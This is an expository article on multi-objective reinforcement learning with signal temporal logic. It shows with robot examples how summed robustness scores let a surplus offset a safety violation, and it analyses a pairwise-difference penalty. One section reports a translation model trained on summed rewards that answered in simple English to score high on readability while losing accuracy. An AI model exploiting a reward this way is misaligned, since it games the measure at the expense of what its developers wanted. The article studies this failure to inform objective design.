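# Conflicting specifications in multi-objective reinforcement learning: total robustness versus balanced satisfaction

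## Policies, specifications and robustness scores

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent has several requirements to meet at once, and doing better on one can mean doing worse on another. For example, a delivery robot that keeps well away from obstacles arrives later. Most learning algorithms need a single number to maximise, so a designer has to decide how to combine the scores on separate requirements. Adding them up is simplest, but it lets a large surplus on one requirement offset a failure on another. The main alternatives reward balance among the scores, or treat some requirements (usually the safety ones) as limits that the agent must meet however well it does on the others.

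### One robot and its runs

A small wheeled robot might have to reach a goal, avoid a hazard on the floor and finish within a time limit. At each time step, it observes its state, such as its position and speed, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Its *policy* assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. A *run*, which many papers call a trajectory or a rollout, is one episode, from the starting state until the robot finishes or a stopping condition ends the episode.

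The *return* of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is usually a little below 1. With γ = 0.9, a run with rewards of 0, 0 and 10 has a return of 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. The robot's wheels can slip, and its policy may choose actions at random, so one policy can produce many different runs. The usual aim of training is therefore to maximize the *expected return*, the average return over all the runs a policy might produce, weighted by their probability. If the robot's return is 8.1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, its expected return is 6.48.

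Some aims are hard to express in this scheme. "Always keep clear of the hazard" is a requirement on the whole run, and a single step inside the hazard violates it, however well the robot behaves afterwards. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) point out in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* that a reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot capture this kind of history. A precise requirement on a whole run is called a *specification*, and expressing one requires a separate language.

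### Three formulas and a table of distances

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. Two of its operators are enough here: F, for "eventually", and G, for "always". Either can carry a time window, such as "between the tenth and the twentieth second". The robot's three specifications are:

- F(distance to goal < 1.5 m): at some moment the robot is near the goal.
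- G(distance to hazard > 0.5 m): at every moment it is clear of the hazard.
- G(elapsed time < 20 s): the run never goes past the time limit.

The first and third follow a pattern that *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2023) uses for simulated robot arms that must reach a target quickly.

STL's *robustness score* measures by how much a run satisfies or violates a formula. The score is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Aksaray, Jones and colleagues, 2016) defines how to calculate it. For a plain inequality, the score at each moment is the margin between the measured value and the threshold. "Always" takes the minimum margin over time, because the inequality must hold at every moment. "Eventually" takes the maximum, because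 holding at one moment is enough. "And" takes the minimum of the scores it joins.

Here is a run in which the robot goes round the hazard and stops after 16 seconds, a metre short of the goal's centre.

| Time (s) | Distance to goal (m) | Goal margin (1.5 − distance) | Distance to hazard (m) | Hazard margin (distance − 0.5) | Time margin (20 − time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | −8.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 20 |
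| 4 | 7.2 | −5.7 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 16 |
| 8 | 4.5 | −3.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 12 |
| 12 | 2.5 | −1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 8 |
| 16 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 4 |

The goal formula uses "eventually", so its score is the largest goal margin, 0.5 m, which the robot reaches only at the end. The hazard formula uses "always", so its score is the smallest hazard margin, also 0.5 m, which occurs at the eighth second. The time formula scores 4 s. The formula "eventually near the goal and always clear of the hazard" takes the smaller of the goal and hazard scores, so it also scores 0.5 m.

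A score also has a physical meaning. If the hazard score is 0.5 m, every reading of the distance to the hazard could be wrong by any amount under 0.5 m and the run would still satisfy the formula. If the robot had been 0.2 m from the hazard at the eighth second, the score would have been −0.3 m, and more clearance at the other four moments could not have raised it. For a robot that drives into the hazard, the distance has to become negative and measure how deep inside the robot is. Schön and Lindemann (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Tasks using Multi-Objective Reasoning*, use such a signed distance to score how well a simulated F-16 avoids a no-fly zone.

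### Satisfying often, or satisfying by a wide margin

Since a policy produces many runs, even a designer with a single formula can choose to maximise either the *probability of satisfaction* or *expected robustness*. The probability of satisfaction counts every success as 1 and every failure as 0, whatever the margin, while expected robustness is the average score. The two measures can rank policies differently. For example, a policy that scores 0.2 in every run always satisfies the formula and has an expected robustness of 0.2. A policy that scores 2 in half of its runs and −1 in the other half satisfies the formula only half the time, but has a higher expected robustness of 0.5.

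Aksaray and colleagues trained one policy to maximise the probability of satisfying a formula and another to maximise expected robustness. In the harder of their two tasks, the agent moved on a small grid and had to keep returning to two regions, visiting both within every window of two time steps. After 2,000 training episodes, the policy trained for probability satisfied the formula in 73.2% of 500 test runs. The policy trained for robustness satisfied it in 93.6%, although it was not trained to maximise that probability directly. Aksaray and colleagues attribute the gap to "partial credit". A near miss gets a better robustness score than a run that fails badly, which gives the learner information about how to improve. Under the probability objective both failures get the same reward, so the learner is in effect searching at random until it first succeeds.

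*Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (Jones, Aksaray and colleagues, 2015), an earlier paper by the same group, reports a starker difference on a similar task. After 1,200 episodes, the policy trained to maximise robustness always satisfied the formula, while the one trained to maximise the probability of satisfaction never did. Both papers' results come from small simulated worlds and limited training. With unlimited training, the probability-trained policy would satisfy the formula at least as often as the robustness-trained one, so the experiments support only the claim that robustness scores are easier to learn from. Robustness scores also have a practical advantage when no policy can satisfy the formula. Every policy then has a satisfaction probability of zero, but expected robustness is still highest for the one that comes closest.

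Jones and colleagues also offer a proof that, for "eventually" formulas and under certain assumptions, the policy with the highest expected robustness also has the highest probability of satisfaction. The proof varies the share of successful runs while holding fixed how good the successes are and how bad the failures are. The bold and cautious policies above differ in all three, so the proof does not apply to them.

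Because of that kind of disagreement, *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) does not maximise expected robustness, which may favour a policy that does very well on a few runs and often violates the specification. It aims for a high probability of satisfaction and gets round the random search in another way. Its method turns the formula into an automaton, a small machine with clocks that tracks which parts of the specification are still open, and gives a reward at each step according to the automaton's state. Near a threshold the reward changes gradually, so it still reflects margins. On five simulated control tasks, the method learned policies that always or nearly always satisfied the full specification. Agents trained directly on robustness scores, with a record of past observations as memory, did much worse once the specification included a deadline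 for returning to a central region.

Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, train without the robustness score. They first compute a tube through space that moves with time, and any run that stays inside it satisfies the formula. The reward is the robot's distance from the tube's wall, positive inside the tube and negative outside. A wheeled robot took about an hour of training to learn a 35-second task with two goal regions and two obstacles. In another test, a cart balancing a pole strayed briefly outside its tube, and they acknowledge that the method gives no hard guarantee of safety.

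### Putting metres and seconds on one scale

The run in the table scored 0.5 m, 0.5 m and 4 s. We can't say whether it did better on time than on safety until we decide how many seconds are equivalent to a metre. The raw numbers depend on the units, so the same run would score 4,000 on time if we measured in milliseconds.

Engineers who search for faults in vehicle controllers call this the scale problem. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, describe a formula that involves both road speed, with margins in the tens, and engine speed in revolutions per minute, with margins in the thousands. One margin can completely mask the other. Expressing the same engine speeds in revolutions per hour makes the problem worse, because a threshold of 4,000 becomes 240,000.

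The common remedy is to compare each score with its possible range. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) uses the example of a car whose speed lies between 0 and 120 and whose engine speed lies between 0 and 4,800. The score for "speed below 50" can range from −70 to 50, and the score for "engine speed above 2,700" from −2,700 to 2,100. A speed score of 45 is therefore close to the best possible, while an engine score of −1,700 is a bit under two thirds of the way from 0 to the worst possible.

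Puranic and colleagues assume that the designer knows such bounds in advance, and rescale every score to a common interval from −Δ to Δ. When the bounds are unknown, the designer can use data instead. *Video2STL* (Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues, 2026), which derives STL formulas from videos of a task, divides each formula's score by a separate scale fitted to successful robot runs. It then squashes the result into the interval from −1 to 1, so that formulas with large raw scores do not dominate.

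For the wheeled robot, the common scale runs from −3 to 3. Zero stays at zero, so the sign still separates satisfaction from violation. A margin of 1.5 m for the goal or the hazard scores 3, as does a margin of 12 s for time, and anything beyond the ends of the scale stays at 3 or −3. A margin of 0.5 m or 4 s therefore scores 1, and the run in the table scores 1 on all three specifications.

The figure of 12 seconds does not follow from the physics. A designer who thought finishing four seconds early was as good as anyone could wish would give the same run a 3 for time. *Causality-Aided Falsification* (2017) equates rescaling vehicle speed and engine rotation with defining the space in which robustness is measured. Whoever sets the scale must judge, before training starts, how much time is worth how much clearance.

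### The shortcut and the detour

A run's *score vector* lists its robustness scores, one for each specification, here in the order goal, hazard, time. The run in the table, called the detour run below, has the score vector [1, 1, 1]. In a second run, the shortcut, the robot drives almost straight ahead, cuts half a metre into the hazard and stops on the centre of the goal after 8 seconds. Its margins are 1.5 m, −1 m and 12 s, so its score vector is [3, −2, 3]. Both runs are invented for illustration.

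One outcome *Pareto-dominates* another if it is no worse on any objective and better on at least one. The detour run would dominate a slower detour that took 24 seconds and scored [1, 1, −1], because the two are equal on goal and hazard and the faster run is better on time. Neither the shortcut nor the detour run dominates the other, because the shortcut scores 2 higher on both goal and time, while the detour scores 3 higher on hazard.

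The *Pareto front* is the set of achievable outcomes that no other achievable outcome dominates. If the robot could manage only these three runs, the front would consist of the shortcut and the detour. Even a single formula can have a front. Schön and Lindemann compute one for the F-16's no-fly-zone rule. One axis is the size of the position errors that the flight path can tolerate, and the other is the size of the timing errors. Tolerating larger errors of one kind means tolerating smaller errors of the other, so computing the two maxima separately would overstate what the flight path can withstand when both errors occur together.

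Specifications *conflict* when no achievable run gets the best achievable score on all of them at once. Puranic and colleagues observe that staying as far as possible from obstacles can delay a robot's arrival, while the quickest route tends to give up some safety margin. Conflicting specifications may still be satisfiable together. The detour satisfies all three, but the robot cannot combine the shortcut's speed and precision with the detour's clearance.

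Dominance is convenient because it compares each specification only with itself. It never compares metres with seconds, and any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores on each specification leaves the front unchanged. However, it treats the shortcut's −2 as just a lower number than 1, although the negative sign means that the robot was inside the hazard. It also does not decide between the two runs. That decision requires a rule that trades one score against another, and under any such rule the choice to count 12 seconds as 3 matters.

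## Why maximising total robustness can leave one objective violated

The simplest way to choose between the shortcut and the detour is to add up each run's scores. The *total robustness* of a run is the sum of the entries in its score vector. Used as a training objective, it means looking for the policy π that maximises

E[ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₙ],

where ρᵢ is a run's robustness score on specification i and E is the average over the runs that π produces. Puranic and colleagues start from this objective for their robot arms, and then show a weakness in it. Runs with the scores [3, 0, 1] and [2, 1, 1] both total 4, although the first is right on the edge of violating its second specification. They prefer the second run, and so they subtract a penalty for differences between scores.

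The shortcut and the detour are a harder case. The shortcut has a total robustness of 3 − 2 + 3 = 4 and the detour has 3, so a learner that maximises the total will take the shortcut and drive the robot into the hazard.

### How a surplus offsets a violation

The general argument has three premises.

1. In a sum, a point gained on one specification makes up for a point lost on any other. This exchange rate stays the same when a score drops below zero.
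2. When specifications conflict, a task may offer runs that gain more on some specifications than they lose on another.
3. A learner that maximises the sum will take every such trade it can find.

The policy with the highest total robustness violates a specification if the best available trade-off pushes that specification's score below zero. The shortcut gains a combined 4 on goal and time, which outweighs its loss of 3 on hazard.

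Adding up the scores lets a gain on one objective offset an equal loss on another, but a violation does not always raise the total. If cutting through the hazard brought the goal and time scores up only to 1.5 each, the shortcut would total 1 and the same learner would go round the hazard. A real learner may also never try the shortcut, and so never learn to take it. Maximising the total can therefore produce a violation, but how often it does depends on the task. The same trades arise when each objective is the interest of a different person. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, warn that adding up users' benefits can leave some users much worse off for the sake of overall efficiency.

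Putting every score on a scale from −3 to 3 also limits how much a violation can lower the total. A robot 1.5 m inside the hazard and a robot 3 m inside both score −3. A run straight through the middle of the hazard, scored [3, −3, 3], would total 3, the same as the detour.

Signal temporal logic instead defines the robustness of "near the goal and clear of the hazard and on time" as the lowest of the three scores, which is −2 for the shortcut and 1 for the detour. Summing rewards the learner for a high total, even though the designer wanted all three specifications to hold. On this scale, a run that violates one specification can still total just below 6, so only a total of 6 or more, out of a possible 9, rules out a violation. With ten specifications, the total would have to reach 27 out of 30.

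One system can use both rules. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues apply the worst-entry rule within a formula, but their method can also run several reward machines (small automata that give out rewards as a task progresses) side by side and add their weighted rewards. Whether success on one requirement can offset failure on another may therefore depend on whether the designer wrote the two as one formula or gave each its own machine.

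### Changing the weights

The hazard can be made to count for more with a *weighted sum*, which multiplies each score by a fixed weight before adding. With a weight of w on the hazard and 1 on the other two specifications, the shortcut totals 6 − 2w and the detour 2 + w, so the detour scores higher once w exceeds 4/3. This threshold is the shortcut's gain on goal and time (4) divided by its loss on hazard (3).

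The required weight depends on the trade. Suppose the robot could also take a line that only clips the edge of the hazard, with scores of [3, −0.2, 3]. Compared with the detour, this line loses 1.2 on hazard and gains a total of 4 on the other two objectives, so the hazard weight must exceed 4/1.2, or about 3.3, for the detour to score higher. A designer who had chosen a weight of 1.5 after studying the original shortcut would get a robot that clips the edge.

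Designers seldom know before training which trade-offs a task allows, so they train, look at the result and adjust. *Closing the intent-to-behavior gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic* (El Mabsout, Abdelgawad and Mancuso, 2025) cites research in which 92% of the reinforcement-learning experts surveyed relied on trial and error to design rewards, and calls the results of such tuning brittle. Relying on weights is a particular problem for safety. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) notes that adding safety as one more objective does not in general guarantee it, because the outcome depends on the chosen weights, and imposes safety as a constraint instead.

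### Outcomes that no weights select

Tuning by trial and error can also fail because there may be no set of weights that produces the behaviour the designer wants. Suppose the robot has a third option, a wide berth, in which it stays at least 2 m from the hazard but stops 1.6 m from the goal, which is 0.1 m too far, and finishes 0.8 seconds late. Its score vector is [−0.2, 3, −0.2]. None of the three runs dominates another, and only the detour satisfies all three specifications.

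| Run | Scores (goal, hazard, time) | Total, hazard weight 1 | Total, hazard weight 1.28 | Total, hazard weight 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | [3, −2, 3] | 4.00 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Detour | [1, 1, 1] | 3.00 | 3.28 | 3.50 |
| Wide berth | [−0.2, 3, −0.2] | 2.60 | 3.44 | 4.10 |

The shortcut has the highest total when the hazard weight is below 1.28, and the wide berth does when it is above. The detour never has the highest total, because it beats the shortcut only at weights where the wide berth beats both. Changing the weights on goal and time doesn't help either, because those two scores are equal in every run and only the sum of their weights matters.

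On a plot with the hazard score on the horizontal axis and the goal and time score on the vertical axis, the shortcut is at (−2, 3) and the wide berth is at (3, −0.2). The straight line between them is at height 1.08 where the hazard score is 1, and the detour is just below it, at (1, 1). For any set of weights, the points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. Moving that line towards the upper right raises the total, and the last run it touches is the winner. Because the detour is below the line between the other two runs, the moving line always reaches at least one of them after the detour, so no set of weights makes the detour the winner.

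The same holds for any outcome where the Pareto front bends inwards, below a straight line between two other outcomes. Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008), in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts*, argued that this is a fundamental limit of reducing several objectives to one number in the usual way. They published three test problems with known fronts for checking how much of a front an algorithm finds. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, give an example from mining. One site yields only one mineral, a second yields only another, and a third yields some of each but less overall. An owner with two kinds of client may well want the third site, but possibly no pair of weights would rank it first.

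Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, measured the effect on a version of Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test in which a submarine looks for treasure on a small grid. More distant treasures are worth more, but each step loses a point. The Pareto front bends inwards and contains ten outcomes. They trained with eleven pairs of weights, for 400,000 steps each, and repeated the experiment ten times. The weighted sums found only the nearest treasure and the most valuable one, and missed the eight compromises between them. An algorithm that keeps track of a set of non-dominated outcomes found nine of the ten.

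In the other test, which had three objectives and a front of unknown shape, the weighted sum did better than the nonlinear rule, but 64 sets of weights produced at most 14 different outcomes. How much a weighted sum misses depends on the shape of the front, which designers usually don't know in advance.

### What randomising repairs

So far each policy has been deterministic and has always produced the same run. Suppose instead that the robot chooses its route at random before it sets off, taking the shortcut with probability 0.4 and the wide berth with probability 0.6. Its average score on the hazard is 0.4 × (−2) + 0.6 × 3 = 1. Its average score on each of goal and time is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × (−0.2) = 1.08. The mixture's average score vector, [1.08, 1, 1.08], dominates the detour's [1, 1, 1].

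The robot can reach every point on the straight line between the two runs by varying the probability. The same is true of any two policies, so randomisation makes the set of achievable averages *convex*, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The front can therefore no longer bend inwards. For ordinary rewards, which add up over time, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, prove that this set is a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners, and that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum with positive weights. They also prove that the second result can fail when only deterministic policies are allowed. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) adds that the corners are deterministic policies, and that a mixture of at most K of them is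 enough for K objectives.

If only averages matter, maximising the weighted sum correctly rules out the detour, since a coin toss does better. Beating a compromise does not always require randomness. Roijers and colleagues describe a task with a single state in which the agent repeatedly chooses between the rewards (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Always choosing (1, 1) maximises no weighted sum, but alternating between the first two choices is better on both objectives if the discount factor is above 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, alternating earns about 15.8 on one objective and 14.2 on the other, while always choosing (1, 1) earns 10 on each.

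For the robot, though, every run of the mixture violates at least one specification, and the mixture's good average comes from combining runs that fail in two different ways. Roijers and colleagues also point out that randomising can be unacceptable in itself, for example when the policy decides a patient's treatment.

Convexity guarantees that some weight puts the wanted 40–60 mixture among the policies with the highest weighted total, but no weight makes it the only one. At a hazard weight of 1.28, the shortcut, the wide berth and every mixture of the two have the same weighted total, 3.44, so the learner may return any of them. At 1.27 the best policy always takes the shortcut, and at 1.29 it always takes the wide berth.

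Ties like this occur wherever the front has a flat face. In Qiu and colleagues' illustration, one action earns (0.2, 0.8) and another earns (0.8, 0.2). With equal weights every mixture scores 0.5, and with any other weights one of the pure actions scores highest. Roijers and colleagues show that for every set of weights some deterministic policy does at least as well as any mixture, so a learner has no reason to randomise. A designer who wants a compromise needs a rule other than a weighted sum.

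### When adding up is the right rule

Despite these limits, weighted sums remain by far the most popular way to combine objectives, according to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026). There are good reasons for this.

If one run Pareto-dominates another, a weighted sum with positive weights always gives it the higher total. Scoring runs by their worst entry can miss the difference, since [1, 1, 1] and [3, 1, 3] get the same score although the second dominates the first. Many nonlinear rules also always rank the dominating run higher, so this property alone is not enough to decide which rule to use.

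A weighted sum has the practical advantage of splitting into per-step rewards. If each objective is a discounted sum of rewards, the designer can combine the rewards at every step and train on the result with any standard algorithm to maximise the weighted total. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this compatibility and convexity as the method's attractions. Nonlinear rules, such as taking the minimum across objectives, usually don't split this way. If one step brings the rewards (0, 3) and the next brings (3, 0), each objective totals 3, so the minimum of the totals is 3, but the minimum at each step is 0 and these add up to 0.

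Total robustness has only part of this benefit. The hazard score is a minimum over the run, so adding it to two other scores does not give a sum over time steps. The expected total still equals the sum of the expected scores, so a learner can estimate each specification's expected score separately.

Some objectives are exchangeable. Roijers and colleagues observe that when a mine sells several minerals, the natural weights are the prices per kilo and the weighted sum is the money earned. Extra sales of one mineral can then make up for a shortage of another. The robot's precision at the goal and its arrival time may be exchangeable in a similar way, at least while both specifications are satisfied. This is much less plausible for the hazard, because arriving eight seconds earlier does not undo a collision.

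### Language models trained on summed rewards

Recent evidence of neglect comes from training language models. Here the policy is the model, a run is the answer it writes, and the rewards are several automatic scores. A common training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), generates a group of answers to each prompt and makes the answers with above-average reward more likely. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that developers generally add multiple rewards together before comparing the answers.

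In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained models in this way to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward measured translation accuracy and the other measured readability. They also tried rescaling each reward by its spread within the group before adding. Another language model compared the translations with those of the untrained model, and this comparison was not used in training. The results for Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, were as follows.

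| Llama-3.2-3B | Accuracy | Readability | Total | Preferred to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.65 | 0.67 | 1.32 | – |
| Trained on summed rewards | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.50 | 35.6% |
| Trained on rescaled rewards | 0.66 | 0.69 | 1.35 | 68.8% |

Training on the plain sum raised readability by 0.23 and lowered accuracy by 0.05. In one example, the model avoided difficult Japanese words by answering with a simple English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy. Training on the sum succeeded by its own objective, since its total of 1.50 was well above the 1.35 of the translations the judge preferred. As with the shortcut, the gain on one reward more than offset the loss on the other.

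The harm varied between models. Two others lost 0.04 and 0.02 in accuracy on the same task, and the judge still preferred their translations to those of the untrained versions in 66% and 53% of comparisons.

Ichihara and colleagues attribute the neglect of one objective to differences in how widely the rewards vary. They show that when rewards vary independently, each one's correlation with the training signal is its standard deviation divided by that of the total. For two equally weighted rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are about 0.2 and 0.98, so the first has almost no influence. Rescaling the rewards evens out their influence, but they are still summed, so a large enough gain on one can still offset a loss on the other.

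A model can neglect an objective even when meeting it would raise the total. Liu and colleagues trained a small model to call software tools, with a reward between −3 and 3 for correct calls and a reward of 0 or 1 for following the required format. When they used a version of GRPO that omits the usual division by the group's standard deviation, the model learned to make correct calls but not to follow the format. When they normalised each reward separately, it did well on both. The first model could therefore have achieved a higher total, so its failure came at least partly from the learning algorithm rather than from the use of a sum as the objective.

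They also found that when one objective was much easier than another, the model often concentrated on the easy one whatever the weights, and even a large weight on the harder objective did not always change this. It worked better to give the reward for the easy objective only once the model's score on the harder one had passed a threshold.

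## Penalising pairwise differences between objectives

As an alternative to a weighted sum, Puranic and colleagues penalise the total score by subtracting the sum of the differences between every pair of scores.

### Scores as nodes, differences as edges

They represent each run as a graph with one node per specification. Each node's value is the run's robustness score on that specification. An edge runs from the higher of two nodes to the lower, and its weight is the gap between their scores. Nodes with equal scores have no edge between them. The shortcut's graph has nodes with values 3, −2 and 3 and two edges of weight 5, both pointing to the hazard node. The detour's graph has no edges.

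The sum of the nodes is the total robustness. The sum of the edges is the *difference penalty*, the sum of |ρᵢ − ρⱼ| over all pairs of specifications. The policy should maximise the expected value of

total robustness − λ × difference penalty,

where λ is a constant that the designer picks, from 0 up to but not including 1. Puranic and colleagues call this quantity the performance graph advantage. A plainer name for it is the *penalised total*.

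Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis first used these graphs in *Learning Performance Graphs from Demonstrations via Task-Based Evaluations* (2022) to infer from demonstrations which specifications should take priority, so an edge was useful information. That version draws an edge only when the gap between two scores reaches a small threshold, so 1.0 and 0.99 count as equal. In their later proposal, the goal is to remove the edges. The ideal policy reaches the same maximum score on every specification in every run, so its graph has none.

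When specifications conflict, no run reaches that ideal, and the best achievable run may well be uneven. For example, a run scored [2, 1, 2] has a difference penalty of 2, so its penalised total is 5 − 2λ, which is higher than the detour's 3 for every λ below 1.

### Two examples from the proposal

The runs [3, 0, 1] and [2, 1, 1] both total 4. The first has gaps of 3, 2 and 1, so its difference penalty is 6. The second has gaps of 1, 1 and 0, so its penalty is 2. The penalised totals are 4 − 6λ and 4 − 2λ, so the second run scores higher for any λ above zero.

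Puranic and colleagues have a further reason to avoid the first run. Their method also infers a weight for each specification from the best runs so far, and the more specifications outscore a given one, the less weight it gets. From [3, 0, 1] alone, their formula gives the three specifications weights of about 67%, 9% and 24%, compared with 58%, 21% and 21% from [2, 1, 1]. Learning from the uneven run would therefore push the learner further towards the specification it already satisfies best. The shortcut would give the hazard a weight of only 6%.

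Their second example shows why the penalty can't be the whole objective. The runs [1, 1, 1] and [−1, −1, −1] both have a penalty of zero, although the first satisfies every specification and the second satisfies none. The run [−1, 2, −1] has a penalty of 6, so a learner that only minimised differences would choose [−1, −1, −1] over it, even though that run is 3 points worse on the second specification and no better on the others.

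The same problem arises in fair allocation, where a planner can achieve perfect equality by giving everybody nothing. *Fair Division Minimizing Inequality* (2018) shows that minimising a standard measure of inequality can conflict with Pareto efficiency even when the planner has to hand out every item. In one case, two people would both gain by swapping items, but the swap would make the division less equal. The conflict disappears if everyone values the items alike.

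### What the penalty does to the robot's choice

The shortcut has a total of 4 and a difference penalty of 10, and the detour has a total of 3 and no penalty. The shortcut's penalised total is therefore 4 − 10λ, which falls below 3 once λ exceeds 0.1.

The wide berth, scored [−0.2, 3, −0.2], has a total of 2.6 and a penalty of 6.4, so it scores below the detour at every λ. The detour therefore wins among the three runs when λ is above 0.1, although no set of weights could make it win under a weighted sum. The penalty intentionally lowers the wide berth's score for having too much clearance relative to its other scores. Puranic (2024), in *Sample-efficient and robust neurosymbolic learning from demonstrations*, worries that safety specifications may overshadow the others and leave a robot that is safe but inefficient.

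The line that clips the edge of the hazard, scored [3, −0.2, 3], is harder to deter. Its total is 5.8 and its penalty 6.4.

| λ | Shortcut [3, −2, 3] | Clipped edge [3, −0.2, 3] | Wide berth [−0.2, 3, −0.2] | Detour [1, 1, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 5.80 | 2.60 | 3.00 |
| 0.1 | 3.00 | 5.16 | 1.96 | 3.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 3.88 | 0.68 | 3.00 |
| 0.45 | −0.50 | 2.92 | −0.28 | 3.00 |

If clipping the edge is possible, the detour scores best only when λ is above about 0.44. A designer who chose λ = 0.2 after looking at the original shortcut would get a robot that clips the edge, as would a designer who chose a hazard weight of 1.5. The penalty depends only on the gaps between scores, so a drop from 0.1 to −0.1 counts the same as any other drop of 0.2. It penalises large violations heavily when the other scores are high, but it doesn't forbid any violation.

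### The penalised total as a sum of sorted scores

The penalised total has a simpler form that needs no graph. Sort a run's n scores from worst to best and call them s₁ ≤ s₂ ≤ … ≤ sₙ. The gap between two scores is the higher minus the lower. The k-th score is the higher one in k − 1 pairs, where it counts as a plus, and the lower one in n − k pairs, where it counts as a minus. In the whole difference penalty it therefore appears (k − 1) − (n − k) = 2k − n − 1 times. Subtracting λ times this from the total gives the k-th score a weight of

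1 − λ(2k − n − 1).

With three specifications, the worst score has weight 1 + 2λ, the middle one 1, and the best 1 − 2λ. At λ = 0.1, these weights are 1.2, 1 and 0.8. The shortcut's scores, sorted from worst to best, are −2, 3 and 3, so its weighted sum is 1.2 × (−2) + 1 × 3 + 0.8 × 3 = 3, as in the table.

This form shows that, with the penalty, the trades a learner will accept depend on which scores are currently high and which are low. Without the penalty, a point gained on any score makes up for a point lost on any other. At λ = 0.1, the learner must gain 1.5 points on the best score to make up for losing one point on the worst. At λ = 0.4, the weights are 1.8, 1 and 0.2, so it must gain 9 points.

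It also explains how the detour can win. The largest weight always goes to the lowest score, so a run's penalised total is the lowest it could get from any assignment of the three weights to the three specifications. At λ = 0.3, the weights are 1.6, 1 and 0.4. The hazard gets 1.6 for the shortcut but 0.4 for the wide berth, where the larger weights go to goal and time. A weighted sum has to use the same weights for all runs, whereas here each run gets the assignment that gives it the lowest total, and the detour's total is 3 under every assignment.

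With two specifications, the weights are 1 + λ for the worse score and 1 − λ for the better one. As λ rises from 0 to 1, the weight on the better score falls to 0, and the penalised total moves smoothly from the plain sum to twice the worse score. This range of λ is exactly right for two specifications, but not for three or more.

### A limit on λ

The best score's weight is 1 − λ(n − 1). It is negative whenever λ is above

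1/(n − 1),

and a learner can then raise its penalised total by making its best score worse. Puranic and colleagues don't state this limit, but it follows directly from their definition. If the best score rises by one point and nothing else changes, the total rises by 1 and each of the n − 1 gaps between the best score and the others also grows by 1. The gain is then smaller than the penalty if λ(n − 1) is more than 1.

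Suppose the robot could follow the detour's path faster and finish in 8 seconds, with scores of [1, 1, 3]. This run dominates the ordinary detour. Its total is 5 and its difference penalty is 4, so its penalised total is 5 − 4λ. At λ = 0.6 that is 2.6, compared with 3 for the ordinary detour, so the robot would get a higher penalised total by going slower.

The proposal's second example has the same problem. The run [−1, −1, −1] has a penalised total of −3, and [−1, 2, −1] has −6λ. When λ is above 1/2, the run that violates every specification ranks higher, a result Puranic and colleagues called undesirable when they rejected the penalty on its own. Before introducing λ, they write the objective as the total minus the penalty, which is equivalent to λ = 1. The two runs then score −3 and −6, so the run that violates every specification still ranks higher.

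Below the limit, a run that dominates another always gets the higher penalised total. Its worst score is at least as high as the other's worst, its second-worst is at least as high as the other's second-worst, and so on, with at least one strictly higher. This guarantees a higher total as long as every weight is positive.

The limit on λ is 1 for two specifications, 0.5 for three, 0.25 for five and 0.1 for eleven. A value below the limit on a small task can therefore exceed it when a designer adds more specifications. One way to avoid this is to choose α between 0 and 1 and set λ = α/(n − 1), which keeps the best score's weight at 1 − α for any number of specifications.

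The values of λ that Puranic reports using do not exceed the limit, though two tasks are exactly at it. The dissertation lists λ = 0.9 for three tasks with two specifications each, 0.3 for opening a door, which has three, and 0.5 for two tasks in which a robot has to avoid a hazardous area. Those last two tasks also have three specifications, so the best score has zero weight in the penalised total. The total is then 3 for both [1, 1, 1] and [1, 1, 3], so it does not reward the robot for improving from the first to the second. Training may still favour the second, because the learner can receive the penalised total as a bonus on top of other rewards.

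Keeping λ below the limit also restricts how much protection the penalty can give. Suppose the best detour were slightly worse, at [0.8, 0.8, 0.8], with a total of 2.4. The line that clips the hazard would score higher than this detour at every λ up to about 0.53. With three specifications, any λ large enough to keep the robot out of the hazard would also reward it for taking longer than necessary.

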